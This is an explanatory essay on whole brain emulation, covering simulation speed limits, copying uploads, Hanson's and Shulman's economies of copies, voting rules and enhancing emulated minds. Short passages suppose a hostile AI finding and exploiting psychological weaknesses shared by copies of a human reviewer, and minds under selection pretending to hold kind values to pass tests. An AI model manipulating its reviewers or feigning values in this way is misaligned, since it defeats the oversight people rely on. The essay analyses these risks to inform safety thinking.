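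Running the Fudan model faster would not have produced a person who thinks faster. *Imitating and exploring the human brain's resting and task-performing states* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared a 20-billion-neuron version of the model with brain scans of the person whose anatomy the model used. Each model neuron had about 100 inputs, whereas a real neuron has thousands. At rest, the correlation between simulated and real scan signals averaged 0.62. Those signals reflect blood oxygen in blocks of tissue containing very many neurons, so a match is weak evidence that any particular neuron behaves correctly.

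Press coverage has sometimes treated planned simulations as finished ones. Futurism's *Computer Brain* reported that a team at Jülich in Germany had shown that a network matching the human cortex's 20 billion neurons could run on JUPITER, a new European supercomputer. Golosio and colleagues project that JUPITER could hold such a network, but the largest one they ran had 230 million neurons, on 1,024 GPUs of an Italian machine.

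| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of cortex | 77,169 | 300 million | 4 Graphcore chips | 22.7 times faster than real time | Schöfmann and colleagues |
| Macaque visual cortex (patches) | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | 32 GPUs | about 15 times slower | Golosio and colleagues |
| Mouse cortex, detailed neurons | almost 10 million | 26 billion | Fugaku | about 32 times slower | *Simulation of How Brain Works* |
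| Human scale, simple neurons | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65 times slower | *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* |

The table shows that nobody has yet run anything close to a human brain in real time, let alone faster. These models differ in detail and hardware as well as size, so they can't be used to work out how speed would fall if one model grew only in size.

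### Memory and connections between chips

Most of the lost time is spent moving data. When a neuron fires, the computer has to look up thousands of synapses scattered across its memory and do a small calculation for each. Schons calls this bottleneck a "memory wall". Fudan's *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) likewise concluded that memory size and data transfer speed were the obstacles to a fast human-scale simulation, and Zanichelli and colleagues say the same about simulating mammalian brains in general.

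Graphcore's chips get around the memory wall by putting very fast memory next to each processing core, but each chip has only about 0.9 gigabytes of it. Schöfmann and colleagues needed four chips for 300 million synapses, so at the same density a human brain's 100 trillion would need more than a million chips. Messages between chips would then have to cross a large building, which would largely cancel the advantage of having memory close by.

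Computer networks are also poorly suited to messages between neurons. Feng and colleagues found that the average message in their simulation was 357 bytes, while network links work best with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. Each process had to send messages to about 19,000 others on average. Their software uses the network better by bundling messages going the same way and passing them along in stages.

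A brain simulation can save computer memory by generating synapses from a random-number formula, and regenerating the same ones whenever it needs them, instead of storing every synapse. Feng and colleagues use this method, and Golosio and colleagues note that the Fudan model does not store individual synapses either. The method works because the wiring in these models is largely random. It would not work for an uploaded person, because a person's synapses hold their memories. An emulation would have to store each synapse separately and keep changing it as the person learned. Human-scale simulations have therefore left out some of the work that would slow an upload down most.

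### A ceiling of about five times human speed

A human emulation on GPUs like those in today's AI data centres could run at most about five times faster than real time, by a rough estimate. The estimate assumes 20,000 H100s, a widely used NVIDIA chip, which is the number Schons gives for a human-scale model with even the simplest neurons. Together, the chips have enough fast memory for about 16 bytes per synapse, and each would simulate 4.3 million neurons.

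If the model divides each neuron into five compartments, updating the neurons takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second of experience. The GPUs could do at most about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ operations a second using low-precision numbers, which limits the emulation to just under nine times real time, before counting any work on synapses.

Each GPU needs about 11 microseconds per step to update its neurons. At five times human speed, the whole step has to finish in 20 microseconds, which leaves about 9 for synapses and messages. At ten times human speed, it has to finish in 10 microseconds, which is less than the neuron update alone takes.

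The estimate depends on several optimistic assumptions:

- Five compartments per neuron are enough detail, and low-precision numbers do not distort the person's thinking.
- The program updates synapses only when signals arrive, and it can do so efficiently on GPUs, which handle scattered memory badly.
- The data needed for learning fits into memory, perhaps because the brain works just as well without its weakest synapses.
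- All 20,000 GPUs can exchange messages within the few microseconds left over.

The last assumption looks especially generous, given that one hop on LineShine takes over a microsecond and a message may need several. An emulation running at five times real time would also be more than 300 times faster than the Fudan run, while simulating more detailed neurons and more synapses. But the maximum speedup depends on the number of chips and the network. With 40,000 GPUs and a 5-microsecond exchange, a step would take about 10.5 microseconds, for a speedup of 9 or 10. With unlimited GPUs and the same network, the speedup would approach 20, the limit set by messaging. These estimates leave out the slowdown from encrypting the emulation to protect it from the owner of the hardware.

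### Thousandfold and millionfold speeds

Some well-known writing on emulation assumes much greater speeds. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines a society in which a typical emulation runs about a thousand times faster than a human. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes an emulation at 10,000 times human speed that could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. Bostrom uses these examples to illustrate the effects of speed and does not predict when anyone will reach it.

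Both writers assume much later hardware than racks of GPUs. Hanson's main argument is that brains do almost everything in parallel, so engineers can make an emulation faster by adding hardware, at a cost roughly proportional to the speed. This is right about the processing limit, but for the messaging limit the added hardware also has to be compact enough for signals to cross it quickly. Engineers would probably have to build circuits specially for brains, with memory and processing in the same place.

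An engineer commenting on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* described a machine with a separate multiplying circuit for every connection in a neural network. At the clock speed of an H100 GPU, it could run one to two million times faster than a brain, if neurons work at one or two thousand steps a second. But a network with 175 billion connections would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100 contains, and a human brain has several hundred times as many connections.

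Another commenter replied that a single chip with 10¹⁵ such circuits would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes so long to cross a kilometre that the chip's clock could tick only about 300,000 times a second, 300 times the brain's rate. The engineer answered that nobody would build it as one chip, since thousands of smaller chips with optical links could each keep a fast clock. But signals would still take time to cross the whole machine, delaying any thought that depends on them. To reach a millionfold speedup, engineers would have to make the circuits much smaller or stack them in three dimensions.

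Heat makes it harder to run an emulation faster. Schöfmann and colleagues measured about 13 billionths of a joule per signal delivered to a synapse. With AI Impacts' range for the number of signals, a human emulation would use between 0.24 and 8.4 megajoules per second of experience. At 10,000 times human speed, it would need between 2.4 and 84 gigawatts, at least the output of two large nuclear reactors. All of that power would turn into heat inside a building small enough for the messages to arrive in time.

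The brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows hardware far more efficient than today's computers. At the brain's efficiency, a mind running 10,000 times faster would need only 200 kilowatts. Hanson's thousandfold speed therefore looks possible in principle, but only with hardware much closer to the brain's density and efficiency than anything available now. A superintelligence might be able to design such hardware, but it could also use the same advances to speed itself up, so better chips alone would not help uploads catch up.

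### One calendar year at 5, 100 and 10,000 times human speed

The table shows how a calendar year, and some common delays, would feel to an uploaded person at three speeds.

| Speedup | One calendar year | A colleague's one-minute reply | A one-day experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 years | 5 minutes | 5 days |
| 100 | 100 years | 1 hour 40 minutes | 100 days |
| 10,000 | 10,000 years | about a week | 27 years |

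An emulated researcher running at five times human speed could finish the work of a typical doctorate in a calendar year. A faithful emulation would presumably need sleep, so it would be awake for only a little over three of the five years it experienced. At 100 times human speed, it would experience 100 years in a calendar year, longer than most human lives. At 10,000 times, it would experience 10,000 years, about twice the length of the history of writing.

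AI systems already write much faster than people. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates that a language model could produce about 50 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, because each token required about 200 matrix multiplications in sequence and an efficient multiplication took about 100 microseconds. In the comments, its author converted this to roughly 20 words a second, compared with one word a second for a person typing quickly. Specialised chips have since run some models at more than 1,000 tokens a second, or about 400 words a second by the same conversion.

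An upload running at five times human speed would type about five words a second, slower than either of these AI systems. At 100 times human speed, it would type faster than the slower system but not the faster one. Typing speed is only a rough guide to thinking speed, because a person may think for an hour before writing a sentence, and many AI systems write out pages of reasoning before they answer. Still, a fivefold speedup probably wouldn't let an upload follow a superintelligence's work as it happened. A hundredfold speedup might, if the superintelligence were no faster than today's AI systems and the upload could understand the work.

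### Where extra speed stops helping

Much of science involves waiting for physical processes. Neurons grown in a laboratory, for example, take one to three months to mature, however fast the researcher thinks. Suppose a project would take an ordinary scientist four years, three spent thinking and one waiting for experiments. An emulation running at five times human speed would finish it in about 19 months, and one running at 100 times in about a year and 11 days. Speeding the emulation up from 100 to 10,000 times would save only about 11 more days.

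A fast emulated researcher could use the time spent waiting for results to plan better experiments, work on other projects or replace some experiments with simulations. Running faster would help most in mathematics and programming, where almost all the work is thought and calculation. It would help much less in medicine, where researchers have to wait for patients to respond to treatment. A superintelligence would face the same delays, which would reduce its advantage over emulated researchers in fields that depend on experiments, though it might need fewer experiments to reach the same conclusion.

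Conversation with ordinary people would also become difficult. A fast upload could pause or slow down while waiting for a reply, but would then lose some of its advantage over the AI. Someone who ran continuously at 100 times human speed would pass the longest recorded human lifespan in about 15 months. Nobody knows whether a human memory and personality would remain stable for that long, especially with most other people seeming almost frozen.

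Running an emulated mind faster would not increase how much it can hold in mind at once. If some of a superintelligence's ideas required grasping more connections at once than a human brain can, a fast upload could study them for centuries and never understand them, just as Vinge's sped-up dog would never reach human insights.

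## Copying uploaded people

An uploaded person would be stored as data, so anyone with the data and a second machine could start a second copy. Both copies would have the same childhood memories and skills, but they would lead separate lives from then on. Copying also gets around the messaging limit on speed, because two copies can work together by talking or writing even if their machines are far apart. Each copy would need as much hardware as the first.

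Copying would save a great deal of training. An uploaded surgeon who had trained for 12 years could be copied to make 1,000 surgeons, or about four days of training for each. If humans needed 1,000 experts in a new field to keep up with AI, only one person would have to learn it.

### Copies made for an hour's work

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy run by copied people, or "ems". Hanson assumes that engineers can copy ems and change their speed but cannot usefully redesign them. Employers would copy only the most productive workers, and most wages would go to about 1,000 "clans", each made up of all the copies of one original person. Copying would make skilled labour so plentiful that competition would push wages down to within roughly four times the cost of running an em.

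Most work would go to "spurs", copies that an em makes at the start of a working day and that retire or end by the time the day is over. Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, presumably because nobody has to pay for their rest, but what they learn on the job is lost. Many of their tasks would last about an hour. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) quotes the reasoning that tiredness lowers mental performance by about 0.1% a minute, so people need a break every hour or two.

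The review illustrates this with an emulated surgeon who sleeps well for one night and saves a copy in the morning. When the working copy gets tired, it finishes its operation, and a new copy started from the saved one does the next. The hospital never has to run the emulation through another night's sleep. This works only because the surgeon does not need to remember yesterday's patients.

In *Digital People FAQ*, Karnofsky suggests that temporary copies could work fast and then, instead of ending, retire at a slow speed, which costs very little. In an example from Slate Star Codex, if running an em for a year costs $100, running it at a thousandth of the speed costs 10 cents a year, which $10 in savings would earn at 1% interest. The retired copy would experience about one week every 20 years. Karnofsky also imagines people making hundreds of copies to try different ways of solving a problem,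 then making more copies of whichever did best.

Hanson suggests that temporary copies could also let someone judge secret evidence without seeing it. Two people each put a copy of themselves into a sealed "safe" that lets out only a yes or a no. Inside, one copy shows the other the evidence, and the people outside learn whether it was convincing.

Hanson's economy depends on AI being less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive, so that employers still want ems' labour. AI progress has made that assumption very doubtful. His account is still useful for working out what copied people could do, but it is little help in judging whether they could compete with AI. Even in 2016, Hanson expected only that his book would usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if its assumptions held, and at least 10% overall.

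### Superorganisms

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Carl Shulman, 2010) describes how a superorganism, a group of related emulations ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims, could use temporary copies. The group would regularly save its members' mental states and pick the one in which they worked best. For each short task, it would start a copy from that state and delete the copy afterwards, freeing the hardware for the next one. If a job required background knowledge, one copy would learn it first, and the group would save that copy as the new starting point. Shulman estimates that this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour.

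Shulman expects larger gains from experiments in education. A superorganism could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, test them all, and use the best one as the template for the next generation. Schools can't run this experiment because their pupils differ from the start. The superorganism could also test copies' loyalty in staged situations and delete each copy before its experiences could change its values.

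Shulman argues that if wages barely covered the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage would let superorganisms outbid emulations who wanted to go on living. Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* on Overcoming Bias that property rights and contracts would achieve most of the same gains more cheaply. An emulation could agree, before being copied, that the copy would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Hanson also thought that a group of short-lived copies of one central person would innovate much less.

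The loss of innovation matters a great deal here, because following a superintelligence's work might require years of accumulated learning. Copies that started from the same state every morning would never get better at it. As Shulman proposes, one long-lived member could keep learning and serve as the starting point for new copies, but then the group's expertise would grow only as fast as one person could learn.

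### How much faster a thousand copies could work

Some parts of a task have to wait for other parts, which limits how much copies can speed it up. Computer scientists calculate the limit with Amdahl's law:

speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/N)

Here p is the share of the work that the copies can divide, and N is the number of copies. If they can divide 95% of a task, 1,000 copies will finish it about 19.6 times as fast as one person would. No number of copies can finish it more than 20 times as fast, because the other 5% takes them as long as it would take one person.

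| Share of the work that copies can divide | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times faster | 1.98 | 1.998 | 2 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

Nobody knows what share of scientific research could be divided among copies, and it surely varies between projects. Copies could easily split up a long list of cases to check, but not a series of experiments in which each choice depends on the previous result.

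The formula also leaves out the time copies spend keeping each other informed. If each of 1,000 copies wrote one page a day, and a page took two minutes to read, each copy would need more than 33 hours a day to read everything. The copies would need managers and summaries, like any large organisation, though they might find each other's notes unusually easy to follow.

Running the copies faster speeds up the whole task, including the part they can't divide. With 1,000 copies at five times human speed, the 19.6-fold gain would become about 98-fold. Amdahl's law matters much less for separate tasks. A thousand emulated doctors could see a thousand patients in the time one doctor takes to see one.

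### Shared blind spots and drifting apart

Copies would be less useful for checking a superintelligence's claims than the same number of different people. If five reviewers each have a 20% chance of missing a flaw in an argument, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is about 1 in 3,000. If the reviewers are copies who all make the same mistakes, the chance is still 1 in 5.

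A hostile AI could exploit the weaknesses that copies of a person share. Bostrom and Shulman point out in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that an attacker could experiment on exact copies of a mind to find its psychological weaknesses, then use the same attack on every other copy. An argument that misled one of 1,000 copies of a reviewer would probably mislead the other 999. Hanson expects uploaded people to work in teams with different sources of information and ways of thinking. This would reduce the risk, but several people would have to be uploaded and trained.

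Copies would grow more different over time. If one spent ten years in a laboratory and another in a parliament, they would know different things and probably want different things. That would make them better at catching each other's mistakes, but they could no longer assume that they shared aims. Replacing them regularly with fresh copies, as Shulman suggests, would keep their aims the same but also bring back their shared blind spots.

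### Whether copies would agree to end

Suppose an uploaded person makes 1,000 temporary copies of themselves in the morning. By evening, 1,001 people remember agreeing to the plan, but 1,000 of them are due to end, and some of those might have changed their minds.

Hanson expects ems to see the end of a short-lived copy as something they choose not to remember, rather than as a death. Shulman compares the copy's end to waking up with no memory of a night of drinking. On this view, the person loses only a few hours, because another copy carries on with their life. Shulman also cites the survey of philosophers on teletransportation, but acknowledges that it did not ask about copies living side by side. Someone could expect to survive teletransportation and still object to being the copy that ends.

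Shulman and Hanson both expect selection to solve much of this problem, because employers would copy people who did not mind. Computational Complexity's *Robin Hanson's Ems* (2016) objects that Hanson expects ems to be more rational than people usually are. A critique on Econlib (2016) asks why employers would not mostly copy the most "robot-like" humans, workaholics who serve without complaint. If they did, the people keeping pace with AI would be very different from the rest of humanity.

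Bostrom and Shulman warn that consent is not enough to protect copies, since one unusually compliant person could agree to be copied into an enormous exploited underclass. Karnofsky imagines a stricter law, under which people may copy themselves only if they can guarantee each copy a reasonably long life, and each copy has its own rights and owes its creator nothing. Running retired copies slowly might satisfy this law with little computing power, though a copy might feel cheated if a life that was long by the calendar felt like a few weeks. Such rules would also need to prevent people from being copied without their consent.

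### AIs can merge what they learn

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, lists three advantages besides intelligence that AIs have over biological humans. AIs think faster, they can copy themselves very easily, and they can learn in parallel on a massive scale and merge the results into one mind. Uploading would give humans some of the speed and the ability to make copies, but no known method merges two emulated brains.

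AI developers routinely train a single model on many machines at once. Each machine holds a copy of the model, works through different examples, and calculates how each of the model's internal numbers should change. The machines then average these changes and apply the result to every copy, so each copy learns from all the examples.

If one copy of an uploaded person learned Chinese and another learned chemistry, neither would know both. They could teach each other, but each would still have to study. A team of 1,000 copies could therefore know far more than any of its members. A superintelligence might instead hold everything its copies learned in one mind, and notice connections that no single member of the team could see.

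Dearnaley's *3. Uploading*, an essay on the ethics of emulation, says that copies which had separated only minutes or months earlier could almost certainly merge, but it does not explain how. Averaging the changes in their synapses might damage both sets of memories, even though recent copies would share nearly all their synapses. Two brains that had learned separately for months would have strengthened, lost and grown different synapses, and each memory would depend on many of them. AI training does average copies, but usually after each small step, before they can grow apart. Hanson also doubts that there would be an easy way to merge copies that had adapted to different tasks.

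### The Navier–Stokes team

AI companies already use copies on a large scale. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Mathematicians had been unable for about 90 years to settle whether the equations for fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. The agents proved that the equations can do so when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the successful group ran about 10,000 agents at once and reached the solution 88 hours after the first agents started. If 10,000 agents worked throughout, they put in 880,000 hours, about what 440 people work in a year.

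OpenAI's researchers tried to stop the agents from all thinking alike by encouraging different approaches and asking some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. When a team of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the researchers gave that solution to agents working on Navier–Stokes. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on the problem.

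Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on a proof, has questioned how OpenAI produced one so fast. OpenAI says it started after hearing rumours of others' progress, but that neither its researchers nor its agents saw Buckmaster's work before its release. Whoever deserves the credit, the project shows that thousands of copies can work together on one very hard problem.

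It is also evidence that a team can succeed despite shared blind spots, since all the agents ran on versions of one model. But mathematics suits this way of working particularly well because a computer can check a finished proof, although converting OpenAI's proof into a checkable form took another 17 hours. A team of copies advising on a tax law couldn't test its advice this way.

Uploads could imitate most of this organisation by dividing into groups and sharing written summaries. Partway through, OpenAI finished training a better version of the model and moved the agents onto it, which uploads could not easily imitate. The owners of an uploaded team could replace everyone with copies of a more expert colleague, but the new members would know only what the old ones had written down.

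The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the text the agents wrote on all the problems they attempted, including Navier–Stokes, would cost about $15 million at the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model. That is expensive for one project but well within a large company's budget. By the time anyone can emulate a human brain, AI developers will probably have had many years of practice at running such teams. Copying would therefore reduce the uploads' disadvantage without putting them ahead.

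### Votes for copies

If every copy had a vote, anyone with enough hardware could win an election. In a town of 10,000 voters, one upload could make 10,001 copies the day before the poll and retire them the day after. Bostrom and Shulman argue that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, societies must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds.

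They tentatively suggest that the law might limit the political power of illegally made copies, even if those copies mattered morally as much as anyone else. Otherwise, people would have an incentive to make more. They also suggest that closely related copies might share some rights and responsibilities, much as the law holds a person responsible for what they did years ago.

Dearnaley proposes giving each original biological person one vote and one set of rights, shared among all their copies and the original, if still alive. Nobody could then gain votes by copying themselves. This seems fair for copies made yesterday, but less fair for a copy who has spent forty years apart from the others and has different opinions. That copy might have a thousandth of a vote, and would have even less if the others made more copies. Dearnaley leaves open how the copies would divide their vote.

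Hanson also expects one vote per em to work badly, and considers weighting votes by speed. Without weighting, someone could run 1,000 copies at a thousandth of human speed for the price of one at human speed, and have 1,000 votes. Weighting would prevent this, but an em running at 1,000 times human speed would have as many votes as 1,000 biological people, so rich people could still buy influence by buying hardware.

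Each of these systems would need a way to find hidden copies or check how fast they ran. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society would have to be able to govern what happens on any hardware capable of running such minds, including privately owned computers. Voting rules would also not limit the other power that copies gain from their numbers, such as their earnings and control of important jobs.

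Dearnaley doubts that humans could control enhanced uploads, because uploads would have human ambitions and might not care about anyone else's interests, including each other's. Dearnaley favours a legal system run by an aligned superintelligence at least twice as clever as the cleverest upload. Under this system, humans would have to give up parity with the AI to be safe from one another.

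## Enlarging and redesigning an emulated mind

A thousand fast copies of an ordinary person would still think the way that person does. To match the quality of a superintelligence's thinking, uploaded people would have to change their brains, which is much easier to attempt in software. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, an online discussion, points out that engineers could make any emulated neuron fire at any moment, set the number of receptors on its surface, and easily repeat an experiment thousands of times. Engineers could enlarge an emulated brain just by adding entries to a list of connections, without having to supply new tissue with blood or thread its fibres through existing ones, as surgeons would in a living brain. But they would need to know which entries to add.

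### What engineers would need to know

The simplest idea is to give the emulation more neurons. Engineers would have to know which regions limit a person's thinking, how the new cells should connect to the old ones, and whether an adult brain can use them. Shulman (2023) notes in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’* that much of the variation in human ability arises during early brain development, which makes it hard to enhance an adult brain very much. Engineers could instead simulate a larger brain growing up from infancy, but that would produce a new person and leave the existing one unchanged.

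A larger working memory might help more than extra speed. Most people can hold only about four unrelated things in mind at once, so an idea with ten interacting parts is hard to grasp however long they think about it. To raise the limit, engineers would have to know what causes it. Adding neurons might work if the brain has too few for the job, but might make no difference if the items interfere with one another.

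Engineers could also alter the rules by which synapses change, so that an upload learns more from each experience. But artificial networks that learn quickly tend to overwrite what they knew before, and the brain's rules may be a compromise between learning quickly and keeping old knowledge. Nobody knows all of these rules, and some work over hours. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Steven Byrnes (2023) describes how people learn to avoid a food that made them sick. Within about half an hour, a new taste sets off two chemical processes in certain neurons. One lasts until about three hours after the taste and the other until about eight, which seems to be how the brain connects the taste with nausea hours later. An engineer who measured those neurons for only a few seconds at a time would miss this rule.

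Direct links to other software would let an upload do some kinds of thinking on an ordinary processor. For multiplication, the software would have to recognise from the pattern of neural firing that the person wanted to multiply, read off the two numbers, and return the answer in a form the rest of the brain could use. Engineers would therefore need to know how that particular brain represents numbers. They could avoid the problem by showing the answer on a virtual screen, but people can already read answers off a calculator. And if the software did most of the thinking, the person would be much like Bostrom's poodles, part of a clever system they did not understand.

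### Do bigger brains think better?

People with larger brains do slightly better on intelligence tests. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 86 studies of more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. Other ways of analysing the data gave correlations from 0.10 to 0.37. Combining studies can mislead if their participants or tests differ, but *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* used a single large sample and found a similar correlation, which *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports as 0.276 in 18,426 middle-aged and older people.

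A correlation of 0.24 means brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in IQ (0.24² ≈ 0.06). Someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average scores 3.6 points higher on average (0.24 × 15). Part of this link may be causal. *Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length* used inherited genetic differences as a kind of natural experiment, and found that people with genes for a larger head in infancy tend to get better test results later. However, genes that enlarge the head may also change the brain in other ways.

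These results can't be extrapolated to a greatly enlarged emulation, because the studies included no brains even twice the average size. One standard deviation of brain volume is roughly 10% of the average. If the whole correlation were causal and the trend stayed linear, doubling a brain would add 36 IQ points, which would put an average person in the top 1%. Making it ten times as large would add 324 points, which is meaningless because IQ scores compare people with one another and nobody scores near that high.

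Size is also a poor guide to ability when the wiring differs. Men have larger brains than women on average, but *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports little or no difference in average intelligence. Elephants and whales have much larger brains than humans, but according to *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition*, they use more of that tissue to run their bodies. Comparing brain size with body size helps, since human brains are about seven times as large as expected for a mammal of human size. But by that measure capuchin monkeys rank above gorillas, even though gorillas generally seem more intelligent.

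An emulation would at least have no larger body to control. It would also avoid some of the disadvantages that kept human brains small, such as the need for more food and the danger of giving birth to a baby with a big head. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Algernon's Law*, proposed that any simple, major enhancement to human intelligence must be a net evolutionary disadvantage, presumably because evolution would otherwise have made it already. Extra neurons may still be an easy enhancement for an emulation, if their main disadvantages were hunger and difficult births.

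But each part of the brain evolved to work with the other parts at their present sizes. People with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, have smaller brains overall but a relatively large frontal cortex. They are often talkative and unusually trusting of strangers, and they struggle with simple problems about shapes. One explanation is that signals from the front of the brain dominate the rest. If so, enlarging one region of an emulation could change a person's character as well as their ability. The evidence makes a modest gain from a slightly larger, well-proportioned brain plausible, but gives no reason to expect superintelligence from a very large one.

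### Evolutionary search on uploaded people

Uploads might be able to improve themselves without understanding how their brains work. They could make 1,000 copies of one person, change each copy's brain slightly at random, give them all the same tests, keep the copy that did best, and repeat. Evolution produced human intelligence by a similar process of variation and selection, and a fast computer could run through the generations much more quickly.

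Experiments on language models show that this kind of search can work on large networks. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used it to adjust every parameter in models with billions of them, which many researchers had thought impractical. Their method makes randomly altered copies of a model, scores each one on a task, and shifts the original towards the alterations that scored well. It did about as well as reinforcement learning, the usual method, with only about 30 copies per round. So few copies may be enough because the score depends on a small number of directions in which the parameters can change, an explanation cited in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026).

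Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, made small random changes to models of different sizes and found that the share of changes that improved performance on a task rose steadily with model size. When they tested 500 altered copies on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming and chemistry, the changes that helped most with one task tended to hurt performance on others. Picking the best 50 copies and having them vote on each answer mostly matched or beat standard training, although some of the gain came from better formatting.

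A human brain is also a large network with varied experience, so small changes to it may also be useful. But the specialisation that Gan and Isola found suggests that such changes may not improve a person's thinking in general, and another experiment is more worrying. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi and colleagues (2026) trained small models to solve a number puzzle. Evolutionary search did about as well as reinforcement learning on the puzzle, but the models got steadily worse at an earlier skill, and their parameters moved about 1,000 times further than with reinforcement learning. The researchers tracked only that one earlier skill. They also used 30 copies per round, so a larger population might do less damage.

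Testing a person would take far longer than testing a language model. If each round required a year of experience, 100 rounds would take 20 years at five times human speed, or one year at 100 times. With 1,000 copies per round, the search would create 100,000 people. Most random changes to a brain do harm, so many of these people would live with mental damage. Only someone who did not find this horrifying would volunteer to be copied, so relying on volunteers would be a bad way to choose whose mind is developed into a superintelligence.

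The main objection to evolutionary search is that selecting for intelligence may change what people value. The tests select for whatever helps a copy pass them, and do nothing to preserve kindness, honesty or loyalty to other humans. If each round moved a person's values one small step in a random direction, 100 rounds would typically move them about 10 steps from where they started, because many of the steps would cancel out. If ruthlessness helped copies do well on the tests, most steps would go in the same direction, and the total could approach 100 steps. Adding a test of values might not help much, since a copy that knew its future depended on seeming kind could pretend.

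Supporters of the idea can sensibly reply that long gaps between rounds would give each improved generation time to look for changes in its values and correct the procedure. They can also reply that the search could stop early, once it had produced people somewhat cleverer than any human, who could then work out how to make further changes deliberately. Either plan would probably be much safer than an unrestrained search. But everyone with the technology would have to be equally patient, because a group that skipped the precautions would get ahead.

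### Whether uploading requires understanding the brain

A random search needs a working emulation to start from. Byrnes, who writes about AI safety and neuroscience, doubts that anyone could build one without first understanding what the parts of the brain do and how. He contrasts two kinds of emulation. One would be a gigantic list of neurons, their properties and their connections, which nobody could interpret. The other would resemble an unusually complicated machine-learning program, with readable learning algorithms and data from one person's brain. Both start with a complete map of a human brain, but Byrnes expects only the readable kind to work.

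Byrnes argues that models built up from individual neurons tend to fail, and that it is hard to find out why. For example, certain neurons release the hormone oxytocin in bursts every few minutes while a baby is feeding. This is easy to describe, but researchers needed about twenty years to explain how the neurons synchronise. They turned out to send chemical signals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals. Byrnes also quotes a book's account of a group of about thirty neurons in the lobster's digestive system. Researchers have known the group's wiring for decades but still can't fully explain its behaviour.

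In both cases, the researchers at least knew what behaviour their model should produce. People emulating a brain they did not understand often would not, so they could not tell whether a missing detail mattered. Many receptors make this even harder to judge, because they set off chains of chemical reactions that can change almost anything about a cell, over seconds or days.

Hanson, whom Byrnes quotes at length, takes the opposite view. He argues that brains evolved to process signals reliably, so the features that carry signals should be largely independent of everything else in a cell. Engineers have already built artificial ears on this principle. If they can model each type of brain cell in the same way, they can emulate the whole brain by combining the models.

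In the written discussion *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, the researcher known as davidad argues that people react too quickly for chemicals to spread far through the brain. He concludes that fast thinking must depend on electrical signals in cell membranes and on the tiny gaps at synapses, so an emulation could leave out most of the cell's other machinery. He thinks it would still need the density of many kinds of membrane protein, and that there is about a 70% chance that measuring these will be a serious obstacle. He also suggests testing the method on organoids, small clusters of human neurons grown in a laboratory. Researchers could record all the activity in an organoid, then slice and scan it, and see whether a model built from the scan behaved the same way.

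Organoids would partly answer Byrnes's worry about checking, because researchers could find errors before they attempted a whole brain. But an organoid does nothing recognisable as thinking, and Sandberg, who took part in the discussion, worries that researchers could adjust a bad model until it fitted the data. Davidad's argument about speed is also much stronger for quick reactions than for following a superintelligence's work, which could require months of learning. One possibility raised in the discussion is that an early upload would be unable to form new memories, like the patient known as H.M. after his brain surgery.

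A commenter on Byrnes's essay proposed training an artificial network to behave like the person, using large amounts of data on what they perceive and do, instead of emulating their neurons. This might produce something useful much sooner, but like the language model trained on a diary, the network could imitate the person without having their memories or motives.

Byrnes seems more likely to be right that emulations would be readable, at least those good enough for decades of new learning. He would prefer them to be unreadable and to mostly break when changed, because people could then run and copy a trustworthy person without being able to turn them into something dangerous, though that person would be left with human-quality thinking. A readable emulation would be much easier to improve, but someone could give it ten times as many neurons and replace its human drives with a desire to raise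 a company's share price. The same knowledge would help people build brain-like AI without uploading anyone, which Byrnes expects to happen within a couple of years of the first uploads, if not earlier.

### The choice between staying human and keeping up

Whatever method engineers used, enhancement would create a dilemma for anyone who hoped to reach parity by uploading:

1. An uploaded person whose brain nobody has changed thinks no better than a human, however fast they run and however many copies they have.
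2. A superintelligence can do intellectual work that no unchanged human could do or follow, even with a great deal of time.
3. So an uploaded person can reach capability parity only through changes that take them well beyond the human range.
4. Changes that large would probably alter the person's values, or leave so little of the original that someone else had taken their place.
5. The purpose of parity was to let existing people, with their own values, understand the world and make their own decisions.

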